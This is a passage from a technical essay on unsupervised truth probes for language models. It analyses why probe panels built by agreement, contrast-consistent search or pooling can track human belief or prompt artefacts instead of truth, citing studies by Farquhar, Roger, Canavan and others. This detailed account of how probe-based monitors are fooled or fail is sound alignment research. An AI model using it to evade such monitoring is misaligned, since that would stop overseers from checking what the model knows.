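Two probes agree when both match $H$ or both differ from it, which happens on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of sentences. The three perpendicular probes with correlated errors also agreed on 82%, so the formula for three sources again gives an accuracy of 90%. Here the 90% is how often each probe matches $H$.

The error grows when the probes vote. A majority of three matches $H$ on $0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 97.2\%$ of sentences, and a researcher who accepts the estimated accuracies will take that figure as the vote's accuracy. Its accuracy about truth is 0.972 × 0.8 + 0.028 × 0.2 = 78.3%. With five probes, the estimated accuracy is 99.1% and the true accuracy is 79.5%. As the panel grows, the estimate approaches 100% and the true accuracy approaches 80%, which is how often people are right. When three probes are unanimous, their shared label has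 a 99.9% probability of being correct under the model, but it is correct 79.9% of the time.

These averages don't show that voting lowers accuracy on the sentences that matter most, those where people are wrong. A single probe is right on 10% of these sentences, a vote of three on 2.8%, and a vote of five on 0.9%. The probes are right on these sentences only when they slip, and voting removes most of the slips.

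A researcher might expect a test of fit to reveal the problem, at least with four or more probes, when there are counts to spare. It can't. The model of Dawid and Skene has one hidden factor, truth, and it implies that the probability of any pattern of labels is

$$P(s_1, \ldots, s_k) = \sum_{y = \pm 1} P(Y = y) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(s_i \mid Y = y)$$

In the example the probability of a pattern is the same expression with $H$ in place of $Y$. Both variables are +1 half the time, and the probes match $H$ at the same 90% rate that the fitted model assigns to $Y$, so every term is equal. The following counts are for four probes and 10,000 sentences, on average:

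| How the four probes split | All read $Y$ with 10% slips | All read $H$ with 10% slips | 74% accurate, errors independent given $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four against none | 6,562 | 6,562 | 3,044 |
| Three against one | 2,952 | 2,952 | 4,735 |
| Two against two | 486 | 486 | 2,221 |

The first two columns are identical, as the symmetry between truth and human belief requires. The last column shows what 74% accuracy would look like if the probes' errors were independent given truth. Someone who knew the probes were 74% accurate could tell that their errors were dependent, but knowing their accuracy requires labels.

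The 80% cannot be worked out from the counts either. If $H$ matches $Y$ on a share $q$ of sentences, each probe's accuracy is $0.1 + 0.8q$. That is 86% when people are right 95% of the time and 58% when they are right 60% of the time, but the estimate from agreement is 90% in both cases. The error depends only on how often people are wrong, which the researcher hoped to learn.

### Arbitrary features in contrast-consistent search

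Contrast-consistent search does not rely on agreement among probes, but it can confuse $H$ with truth too. People who believe a statement generally reject its negation, so $H$ meets the consistency requirement about as well as truth does. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved something much more general. Take any feature $f$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, however arbitrary, and let a probe output $p^+ = f$ for the "Yes" text and $p^- = 1 - f$ for the "No" text. The two loss terms become

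$$\left[f - (1 - (1 - f))\right]^2 + \min(f, 1 - f)^2 = 0 + 0$$

The first term of the loss is zero because the two numbers add up to 1, and the second is zero because one of them is 0. No probe can have a lower loss, so every two-valued feature of questions is an optimal solution.

The second theorem of Farquhar and colleagues covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. It shows that any such probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers without changing its loss. On each question where the probe's answer differs from the desired one, both of its outputs are replaced by 1 minus themselves. For this to hold exactly, they had to correct the original loss, which rewards confidence near 0 but not near 1. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.1 have an original loss of 0.02, while the flipped outputs, 0.2 and 0.9, have a loss of 0.05. With a second term that treats 0 and 1 alike, both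 losses are 0.02.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems prove only that a suitable function exists, not that a linear probe can compute it from the activations or that training will find it. If there are many more questions than activations, usually no linear probe can produce an arbitrary list of answers. The features that the network represents prominently are a much smaller set than the possible lists of answers, and the practical question is whether training finds truth or one of its rivals among them.

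Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla-70B and two smaller models, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B tuned to follow instructions. Besides contrast-consistent search, they ran two methods on the differences between the paired activations: principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, and k-means, which sorts the data into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random seeds and also trained a probe on the true labels. That probe worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the correct answers when the other methods missed them.

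In the first experiment, the task was to say whether a film review was positive or negative, and Farquhar and colleagues ended each text with one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed". On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy at this task, which is chance. Principal components and k-means instead sorted the texts by their last word with 100% accuracy. Contrast-consistent search did the same from many of its seeds but not all, though the seeds differed only in the probe's initial weights. But when the task was to classify texts by topic, principal components and k-means still found the right answers in Chinchilla. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant to the added words than the other models.

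The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. Each text included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, after an introduction that described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. This happened with a single mention of her opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several repetitions in T5-FLAN-XXL.

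The probe may be reading Alice's belief, but Farquhar and colleagues give a simpler explanation that fits the result equally well. Each text ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". A probe that only detects whether this last word matches the word in Alice's opinion would output a high number for the "positive" text when Alice was positive and for the "negative" text when she was negative. Its answers would be identical to hers, and it would satisfy the consistency loss without any representation of what Alice believes.

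The third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion on the text unstated. The prompt contained worked examples in which she classified texts by topic. The modified version explained that she disliked capitalism and so always gave the wrong answer for companies, while she answered correctly on other topics. Half of the test texts were about companies. With Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 seeds of contrast-consistent search gave probes that answered as Alice would on the company texts, and these probes did well on the other topics. Principal components and k-means were mostly right on company texts. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with both prompts, and the T5-11B probes seemed mainly to detect whether a text was about a company.

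Matching words can't explain the third result, so it is better evidence that a probe can pick up the belief of a simulated character. But the prompt also makes Alice's wrong answer the likely next words, so a probe that reads how likely a text is would behave the same way. In all three experiments, the prompt supplies the competing feature. The experiments therefore show that unsupervised methods will follow a prominent feature that competes with truth, but not that general human belief is such a feature when nobody in the text has expressed an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it often will be, because a network that predicts internet text benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe. For the same reason, they doubt Burns's suggestion that truth-like features will be few enough to list and compare.

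Later work has mostly confirmed the weakness and tried to repair it. When Levinstein and Herrmann ran contrast-consistent search on LLaMA 30b with plain sentences and their negations, the loss was consistently low but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature left after the usual subtraction of averages need not be knowledge, and proposes normalising the activations by cluster. This should help with a feature like "Banana", which divides the texts into groups unrelated to the answer, but it's less clear that it would help with $H$. If the clusters followed human belief, normalising within them would remove $H$, but if they followed truth it would remove $Y$, and without labels a researcher can't tell which has happened.

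*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) measures how much a probe's output for one statement depends on the preceding statement, and concludes that truth directions are "context sensitive". Some sensitivity is reasonable, because a premise can be evidence for what follows. But several such probes could also agree on a falsehood because the text has just asserted it.

### Whether networks represent what people believe

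For $H$ to mislead a panel of linear probes, the network must represent it separately from $M$. The most direct evidence comes from stories in which a character is mistaken. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used such stories in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one version of a story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and doesn't see a coworker swap it for almond milk. The statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" is then false, but Noor believes it. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct each story followed by a statement, and fitted probes to the activations of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true for an all-knowing reader, and the other predicted whether the character would believe it.

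Many attention heads supported accurate probes for the reader's view. Most heads were no better than chance for the character's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy, and some heads supported probes for both labels. To test whether the network uses these representations, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction of "true for the character, false for the reader" and asked the model what characters believe. The share of stories for which it answered correctly both when the character was mistaken and when the character was informed rose from 31% to 58%, compared with 32% after a shift in a random direction. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) also finds that many attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, which takes video as well as text, encode a character's belief in linear form.

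The story itself establishes these beliefs, but a network reading a bare sentence about the capital of Australia would have to recall from training what people believe about it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, came closer to this case with false statements that people of some past era believed, such as that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They compared these with false statements on the same topics that people of the era would have rejected. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B separated the two kinds with 95.2% accuracy. The cosine between its weight vector and that of a truth probe was −0.003, within the range expected for two random directions.

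A plain cosine does not settle how similar two probes' outputs are, but the truth probe's scores support the same conclusion. On average it gave +0.41 to statements that were accepted in the era and are still true, −1.10 to false statements that the era believed, and −0.97 to false statements that it rejected. If the truth probe had responded to the era's beliefs, it would have scored the believed false statements higher than the rejected ones. So this network seems to encode what an era believed separately from what its truth probe reads. How much of the 95.2% reflects belief is less certain. A language model wrote the statements, following instructions to produce widely held errors for one group and fabricated claims or already debunked errors for the other, so a probe might partly be recognising plausible theories. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probe might itself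 track coherence or likelihood.

A larger difficulty is that Sturgeon and colleagues define truth by present-day consensus, as nearly everyone who fits truth probes must. Their experiment therefore distinguishes what Darwin's contemporaries believed from what people believe now, but it leaves open whether the truth probe reads $Y$ or present-day $H$, because the two labels coincide on all their statements. The training text also includes modern books that describe the aether as a mistake, which could lead the network to store the old belief and the correction separately. For an error that nearly everyone still makes, the training text may contain no correction. The network may then represent only one label, with $M$ equal to $H$, and no direction would recover $Y$.

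The role-playing experiments in the same study show that $M$ can stay largely fixed while the output changes. After Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on answers in the voice of a historical figure, it identified itself as that person in 98.4% of its answers. On a scale where 0 is the truth probe's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, the scores of falsehoods that people believed in that era rose by only 0.05. When asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model defended these falsehoods 14.2% of the time. More intensive character training raised their scores by 0.124 and the rate of defence to 62%, so training can bring the network's belief closer to the character's. Prompting the model without any training lowered the truth probe's scores for all kinds of statement, but slightly less for those that the character would have believed.

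*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) provides evidence that truth probes read $M$. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that a model had given but could recognise as wrong when asked separately. For instance, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet give her correct birthplace when asked directly. Probes fitted to ordinary question-answer data were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting whether the model would go on to withdraw an answer. When Yang and Jia shifted the activations towards "incorrect", the models withdrew more than 70% of their answers. When they shifted them towards "correct", the models withdrew almost none. A panel of such probes would presumably agree that Clinton was a correct answer.

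### If human belief is faint or has no direction of its own

The problem would be smaller if $H$ were hard to read from the activations, and there is some reason to expect that it is. A network needs a single record of how the world is to predict almost any factual text, whereas human belief varies between groups and matters mainly when the text is about a particular speaker. The network might compute what a speaker believes only when the context calls for it, as in the stories about Noor, and represent no such belief for a bare sentence. If networks represent the beliefs of many groups, as has been suggested, each group's belief might be represented too weakly for a probe to find. But if each belief has its own direction, a weighted sum of them can approximate majority opinion.

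Evidence on how strongly models encode human belief is limited and mostly comes from small models. Zhu and colleagues found that far fewer heads in Mistral-7B encoded the character's belief than the reader's. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work on several model families found that representations of other agents' beliefs shift with prompt changes that should not matter, while representations of the all-knowing view are fairly stable. The same work found that belief representations improve with model size and instruction tuning, so the weakness may be temporary. But truth directions also become more consistent in more capable models, and none of these studies measures how strongly a current model encodes general human belief relative to its own belief.

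If $H$ is present but weak, the damage to the agreement method can be small. Suppose that the network's belief is always correct, so that $M = Y$, and that $H$ matches it on 80% of sentences as before. On each sentence, each probe independently follows $H$ with probability $r$ and $M$ otherwise, and then slips 10% of the time. The actual accuracy and the accuracy that agreement implies are:

| Probability $r$ of following $H$ | Actual accuracy | Accuracy implied by agreement |
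|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 86.9% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 85.8% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 74% | 90% |

With $r$ at 0.25, the estimate is less than one percentage point too high. Swapping $M$ and $H$ does not change the agreement rates, so the last column is the same from top to bottom as from bottom to top. We can therefore expect a small error only if we assume that probes lean towards $M$.

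A test of fit can also distinguish partial influence from full influence. At $r = 0.5$, four probes split two against two on an average of 1,139 of 10,000 sentences, whereas a model with one hidden factor and the same pairwise agreement predicts 893. The gap is about eight times what chance would produce, so the test would detect a second factor. At $r = 1$, the average and the prediction are both 486.

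## Correlated errors and what is gained by pooling probes

Many things can make probes err together, including human belief, an unusual topic, a long sentence or odd phrasing, and a researcher without labels usually can't tell which is the cause. The cause doesn't matter when calculating agreement between probes, because every shared fault enters the calculation as the same term. That term also determines how much better a panel of probes is than a single probe.

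Two sources have correlated errors if, given the true label, an error by one makes an error by the other more likely. Take two sources that are both right with probability $a$ and err as often on true items as on false ones. Without the assumption of conditional independence, the mean product of their labels is

$$\mathbb{E}[s_1 s_2] = (2a - 1)^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(s_1, s_2 \mid Y)$$

The first term comes from truth and the second from shared error. Two probes that agree on 82% of sentences have a mean product of 0.64, and many combinations of the two terms add up to that:

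| Accuracy of each probe | Covariance given $Y$ | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 74% | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The panel that follows human belief is in the 74% row. More unlabelled sentences would make the estimate of 0.64 more precise, but they wouldn't help determine which row applies.

Agreement does put a ceiling on accuracy. For a panel of $m$ sources with average accuracy $\bar a$, whose mean products average $\bar c$ over all pairs,

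$$(2\bar a - 1)^2 \le \frac{1 + (m-1)\,\bar c}{m}$$

This bound holds whatever causes the errors and however unbalanced the labels are, because the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares. Twenty probes that agree on only 58% of sentences have $\bar c = 0.16$, so their average accuracy is at most 72.5%. Twenty probes that agree on 82% can average at most 90.6%, but the data don't rule out an average of 50%. Low agreement is therefore good evidence that a panel is poor, while high agreement is only weak evidence that it is good.

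### Effective votes

Suppose that $m$ probes have equally noisy outputs and that the errors of every pair have correlation $r$. The variance of the error in their average is $(1 + (m-1)r)/m$ times that of a single probe. For independent probes it would be $1/m$ times. The panel is therefore as good as

$$n = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent probes, a number usually called the effective number of votes. With $r$ at 0.5, twenty probes count as 1.9 and a hundred as 1.98, and no panel can count as more than $1/r$, here 2. The first few probes bring most of the gain: three count as 1.5 and five as 1.7. With $r$ at 0.1, twenty probes count as 6.9 and the limit is 10.

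A second limit applies to linear probes that read one activation vector. No pooled probe can achieve a larger gap between true and false sentences than the best linear probe, whose gap is $d$. If each probe in a panel has a gap of $c \cdot d$ and the panel counts as $n$ votes, the average of the probes has a gap of $c \cdot d\sqrt{n}$, so $n$ can't exceed $1/c^2$. Probes that each reach 90% of the best gap count as at most 1.23 votes, however many there are, while probes that reach 30% can count as up to 11. Pooling only excellent probes therefore gains little, but a pool of weak and varied probes may approach the best single probe, which could help a researcher who has no labels with which to find that probe directly.

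### Juries that share their evidence

Effective votes describe the average of the probes' outputs, but a majority vote on their labels can behave quite differently. Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, if jurors are each more likely to be right than wrong and their votes are independent given the truth, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

In 2004 the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List analyzed juries whose members all have the same evidence. The jurors' votes are then independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually below 1. Probes in a panel share the network's activations as their evidence, which is why the accuracy of the vote approaches 80% for the panel that follows human belief.

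As a panel of probes grows, the accuracy of its majority vote approaches a limit that depends on how the probes' errors are spread over the sentences. Let $p$ be the probability that a probe from the panel labels a given sentence correctly. If the probes' errors on each sentence are independent, a very large panel labels the sentence correctly when $p$ is above one half and incorrectly when it is below, so the vote's accuracy is the share of sentences with $p$ above one half.

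Suppose all the probes in a panel are right on the same 60% of sentences, and on the other 40% each probe is independently right with probability 0.35. Each probe is then right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 74% of the time, and two probes agree on 81.8% of sentences. Both numbers are almost the same as for the panel that follows human belief, so the effective number of votes is too. But a majority vote of three probes is right 71.3% of the time, less often than one probe, and as the panel grows its accuracy falls towards 60%. The effective number of votes does not reflect the difference between the panels because it is calculated from pairs of probes.

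Unlabelled data from a large panel show how the probes split on each sentence, for example 65 against 35, but not which side is right. If the larger side were right on the 40% of sentences that are difficult, each probe would be right 86% of the time and a majority vote of many probes would almost never be wrong. Every count of agreement would be the same if the larger side were wrong.

### Twenty perpendicular probes

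*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reports a direct attempt to count the truth probes in a network. Roger ran contrast-consistent search on UnifiedQA and on GPT-J, an older model trained only to predict text. He used only datasets on which a probe fitted with labels was right at least 90% of the time. After finding one probe, he repeated the search for twenty rounds, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, when he searched all the datasets together, it fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second.

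Roger concluded that the network has many truth-like directions and that it might be hard to find the one that corresponds to the network's beliefs. A weighted sum of two such directions is often also a good probe, so there are far more than twenty candidates.

He then averaged the activations of true statements and of false statements, and removed the direction between the two averages. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search fell to about 50%, and so did that of probes fitted with labels. A single direction therefore held all the information about truth that a linear probe could use, although contrast-consistent search had not found that direction.

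Burns replied in the comments on Roger's post that the experiment doesn't show that there are many functionally different features. If two groups of points are far apart in a high-dimensional space, many planes will separate them. If the twenty probes sort the sentences into roughly the same two groups, Burns would regard them as equivalent. He took the removal experiment as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature.

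The removal experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Once the average activations for true and false sentences are made equal, every linear probe has the same average score on both, and this holds for almost any data. The rotated probes, which are exactly independent given $Y$, would also fall to chance, so the experiment does not distinguish independent probes from near-copies.

The commenters also discussed a simple example in which every number in a vector is the same variable $X$ plus its own tiny amount of noise. The axes are perpendicular, yet a probe on any one of them recovers $X$ almost perfectly. If $X$ is truth, the probes make hardly any errors, and those few are independent, but if $X$ is the network's own imperfect estimate of truth, all the probes repeat its errors. Telling these cases apart for real probes would require labels and a count of the wrong answers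 the twenty probes share, which is close to what Burns asked for.

The limit on effective votes gives a partial answer without that count. Suppose the best linear probe on these datasets is right 95% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 3.29 if the noise is normal. A probe that is right 91% of the time has a gap of 2.68, so $c = 2.68/3.29 \approx 0.81$. If all twenty probes were that good, they would count as at most 1.5 independent votes, even though their directions are perpendicular. The limit would be higher if the best probe were much better than 95%.

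Roger also tested probes with random weights. On some of the easier datasets they were right 75% of the time on average. Part of this is an artefact, because the evaluation uses the test labels to choose the better of a probe's two readings, and this lifts pure guessing slightly above 50%. Still, 75% is high for a direction that nobody has fitted to anything. If the noise is normal and spread over many dimensions, the expected accuracy of a random probe is

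$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{|\delta|}{2\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,S}}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class averages and $\mathrm{tr}\,S$ is the total variance of the noise. This equals 75% when the difference between true and false accounts for half of all the variance in the activations. On such datasets truth is probably the most prominent feature there is, and almost any method will find it. Burns doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets, and he noted that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors.

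### How often different methods agree

Probes from different fitting methods might make more varied errors than probes from repeated runs of one method. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in their fifth experiment, which compared contrast-consistent search with principal component analysis, a method that makes no explicit use of the logic of negation. Farquhar and colleagues counted how often the two gave the same answer and compared this with the agreement they would expect from independent methods of the same accuracy, which is

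$$a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$$

The two methods agreed more often than this in every case. Farquhar and colleagues saw the agreement as evidence that the consistency condition does little, and that results about current methods may also apply to future methods based on different ideas.

With labeled sentences, we can also calculate how often two probes are both wrong from how often they agree. If the probes have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and agree on a share $A$ of sentences, both are wrong on $(A + 1 - a_1 - a_2)/2$ of them. For example, if each is right 85% of the time and they agree on 90% of sentences, both are wrong on 10%, so two thirds of each probe's mistakes are shared. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2.25%.

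Probes that share a bias towards one answer can agree more often than the formula predicts, even if their errors are independent given $Y$. Suppose two probes label every true sentence correctly but only 60% of the false ones, with independent errors on the false ones. If half the sentences are true, each probe is right 80% of the time, so the formula predicts agreement on 68% of sentences, but they agree on 76%. Dawid and Skene's model allows for this by giving each source separate error rates for true and false items. The comparison by Farquhar and colleagues uses one accuracy per method, so some of the excess agreement they found could come from a shared bias.

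The two methods are also more similar than their descriptions suggest. EleutherAI point out that principal component analysis on contrast pairs already implies consistency under negation. The score is a weighted sum of the difference between the "Yes" vector and the "No" vector, so swapping the two texts reverses its sign. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (Emmons, 2023) argued that the consistency loss has only a small effect, and Farquhar and colleagues cite the same analysis for the estimate that principal components are 97% to 98% as effective as Contrast Consistent Search. Both methods use the same pairs of texts and the same activations, which seem to account for most of what they find. Combining one probe from each method therefore probably gives little more evidence than using a single probe.

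### Directions that change with the task, layer and prompt

Some recent studies find truth directions that differ a great deal, which seems to offer more varied panels of probes. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to seven question datasets, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Their probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct, which is slightly different from predicting whether a sentence the model reads is true. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5. The exceptions were probes for similar tasks. Those for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and NQ, had a cosine above 0.7, and each worked on the other's questions. Most other pairs transferred badly.

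Sparse probes use only some of the 3,584 activations. The sparse probes fitted for TriviaQA and NQ shared more than 30% of the activations they used, and most other pairs shared less than 15%.

A panel of seven such probes provides fewer than seven useful sources on any one question, because most of the probes have little to contribute. For example, an arithmetic probe that performs at chance on biology questions adds nothing to the vote on them. The best weighted vote of independent sources weights each source by the natural logarithm of its odds of being right. That weight is 2.2 for a source that is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for one that is right 60% of the time, and zero for one that is right 50% of the time.

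A probe that performs at chance also upsets the estimation of the other probes' accuracies. Suppose three independent probes label biology questions and are right 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. With answers coded as +1 or −1, the mean product of the first two probes' answers is 0.48, and the two mean products that involve the third probe are zero. The formula for the first probe's accuracy then contains $0.48 \times 0 / 0$. With 1,000 questions, sampling error would typically shift each zero by about 0.03 in either direction, and the estimate could be almost anything. This is why the theorem about three sources excludes sources that are pure noise. A researcher without labels may not know which probes are pure noise, although a mean product near zero with every other probe would be a clue.

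Azizian and colleagues tested whether the other tasks' probes could together replace a missing one. They held out one dataset and combined the other six probes, using the held-out dataset's labels to choose the best weights they could find. The combination performed worse than a probe fitted directly to the held-out dataset. Performance also dropped substantially when they trained one probe on the other six datasets together. Part of the signal for the held-out task lay outside the span of the six probe directions.

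Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as a sum of the seven separate probes' weights, and both were only slightly worse than a probe trained for the task in hand. They think this confirms that the directions are nearly perpendicular, since overlapping ones would have interfered with one another. But perpendicular directions alone don't explain why so little accuracy was lost. Suppose all seven probes' outputs varied equally and independently on biology questions, and only one of them carried information about truth there. The gap between true and false answers, measured in standard deviations, would then be $1/\sqrt{7}$ as large for the sum as for that probe. If that probe were right 95% of the time, the sum would be right 73% of the time. Since the actual loss was slight, the other six probes' outputs must either vary little on biology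 questions or contain some information about truth.

Training on more varied tasks may help. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and others in which probes trained on one task failed on other tasks, but generalised better when trained on more than 40 datasets. Roger also found that a single probe from contrast-consistent search worked about as well across all his datasets as separate probes did. But these were standard question-answering datasets that the model could already solve, and the probe read truth after a suggested answer, so the datasets were probably more alike than biology and arithmetic are.

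Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts became accurate in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while probes for arithmetic, and for counting how many of several cities lie in a country, became accurate in much later layers. A panel with one probe per layer would therefore include many probes that perform at chance on arithmetic.

Poulis and colleagues trace the early probes' reversed labels on negated sentences to two directions. The first separates true from false whatever the form of the sentence, and the second reverses when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7 the second direction accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the first for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and in later layers the first accounts for the larger share.

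Suppose a researcher applies three probes from neighbouring early layers to an even mixture of affirmative and negated sentences. Each probe is right on nearly all the affirmative sentences and wrong on nearly all the negated ones, so its accuracy is close to 50%. If their thresholds are similar, the three probes agree on almost every sentence, and the formula for three sources will estimate each one's accuracy at nearly 100%. Adding a probe from a late layer would reveal a conflict, since it would agree with the early ones on only about half the sentences. The researcher couldn't tell from the unlabelled data whether the early probes or the late probe were right, and in a vote the early probes would win three to one.

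The wording of the prompt has similar effects. In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. With a plain prompt, the unsupervised methods did poorly on Chinchilla-70B. Accuracy improved when the prompt began with an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths, whether or not the instruction was addressed to a fictional professor. Roger found that on GPT-J, ending the text with "That's right!" made contrast-consistent search much less accurate at the last layer, though not eight layers earlier. The phrase did not affect probes fitted with labels at either layer, so the activations still contained the answer and the search had found something else.

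### Experiments on pooling

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2024) argues that a method for reading a network's knowledge can usefully be combined with the model's outputs or human annotators even if it is no more accurate than they are, as long as its errors are decorrelated with theirs. Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when their errors are less correlated. Suppose that a probe and an annotator are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of items and are right on 94% of those. If instead they are both wrong on 10% of items, they agree on 80% and are right on 87.5% of those.

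An early candidate for such a pair was a probe and the output of the network it reads. According to Poulis and colleagues, a 2023 study by Liu and others documented three kinds of disagreement between the two and found that probes are often better calibrated when the output is uncertain. The two sources have even more in common than two annotators do, since the network computes its output from the same activations the probe reads. But the output also depends on what kind of text the network is continuing, so it can differ from a probe when a prompt is misleading.

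Adding up the outputs of several linear probes is the same as using one linear probe whose weights are the sum of theirs. A reader of Roger's post asked whether a combination of his twenty probes would beat the best one. Roger expected little gain, reasoning that if a combination of probes fitted with labels were better, the fitting would already have found it. Another reader objected that an average will often do better on new sentences, because it cancels errors from fitting each probe to a limited sample. Both can be right, because averaging reduces those fitting errors but not the errors that the activations cause in every probe.

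Farquhar and colleagues found that pooling over prompts had little effect when they compared probes trained on several prompt templates with probes trained on one. Training on several templates gave slightly better results on questions about a passage for two of the three models, and slightly worse results on film reviews for Chinchilla and on topics for T5-11B. They then used a single template in their main experiments.

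The most thorough test of pooled truth probes is by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They reasoned that truth might be one of several prominent features in the activations, even if it isn't the most prominent. They built pools of 128 or 256 probes, either with random weights or from the leading principal components of the differences between contrast pairs, and tried two ways of combining them.

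The first pooling method, consensus weighting, uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current pool on more than half of the training items. The second uses a labelled set of easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. Each probe's weight grows steeply with its AUROC on those statements, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.8 has about 20 times the weight of one at 0.5.

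In one set of tests, Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to compare methods for picking the correct one of two solutions to a school-level maths problem, then added a distraction unrelated to correctness. When the prompt said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When one solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when one was in a different tense, within 2 points. Probes that simply followed the professor would nearly always agree with one another while being right only half the time.

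Other tests used features that occur naturally in the data. Short political statements from a fact-checking site had two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. With a prompt about leaning, all the methods mostly reported leaning. With a prompt about factual correctness, all of them except the pools of principal components still matched leaning better than correctness. On comments from a news site, with a prompt about whether each was sexually explicit, every method except one based on repeated prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The pools of principal components did not help there. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the team's published summary, describes the benefit of pooling as occasional and unreliable.

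Consensus weighting is likely to favour prominent features. A plain sum of random weight vectors mostly cancels, so the pool gets its direction only from the rule for reversing probes. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the differences between paired activations in the training data. If outputs are roughly normal and centred on zero, a new probe with weights $w$ agrees with a pool with weights $v$ on more than half the items exactly when $w^\top C v > 0$. After the reversals, the added vectors average out to a vector along $Cv$. Repeated multiplication by $C$ is a standard way of computing the leading principal component, so the pool tends to drift towards the direction in which these differences vary most. The pool is still noisy, because it has only 256 random probes in 4,096 dimensions. If the direction of greatest variation follows political leaning, the consensus probably will too.

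The probes were pooled because one of them might track truth, but consensus weighting doesn't single that one out. If one probe in ten tracks truth and the other nine track political leaning, the pool tracks political leaning, and a vote among the probes would produce a more confident result than any one probe. Pools of principal components may have avoided this problem on the political statements because leaning was concentrated in a few components while correctness was spread over many, but Canavan and colleagues don't establish the reason. When they rescaled the probes to give each equal influence, results got worse on the maths problems with the professor's answer.

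Rare failures are even harder to detect. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only a probe fitted solely to the easy labelled statements exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on the 8B model.

The formula for unbalanced labels suggests why agreement would be a poor guide in such data. When 99% of items are safe, the factor $1 - b^2$ is 0.04. If two detectors are each 90% accurate on both kinds of item, the difference between safe and malicious items contributes only 0.025 to their covariance, compared with 0.64 in balanced data. If their errors have a correlation of 0.14, shared error contributes 0.05, twice as much as the signal.

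## Sparse dependence with truth as the only hidden factor

When two probes agree more often than their accuracies predict, the excess is shared error, but a researcher without labels can't measure it from one pair alone. Measuring it is easier if most pairs share no error, because those pairs agree only because of truth and the few that do share errors stand out. Methods for this situation come from weak supervision, which trains a classifier on labels from many imperfect rules instead of hand-assigned labels.

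### The dependency graph

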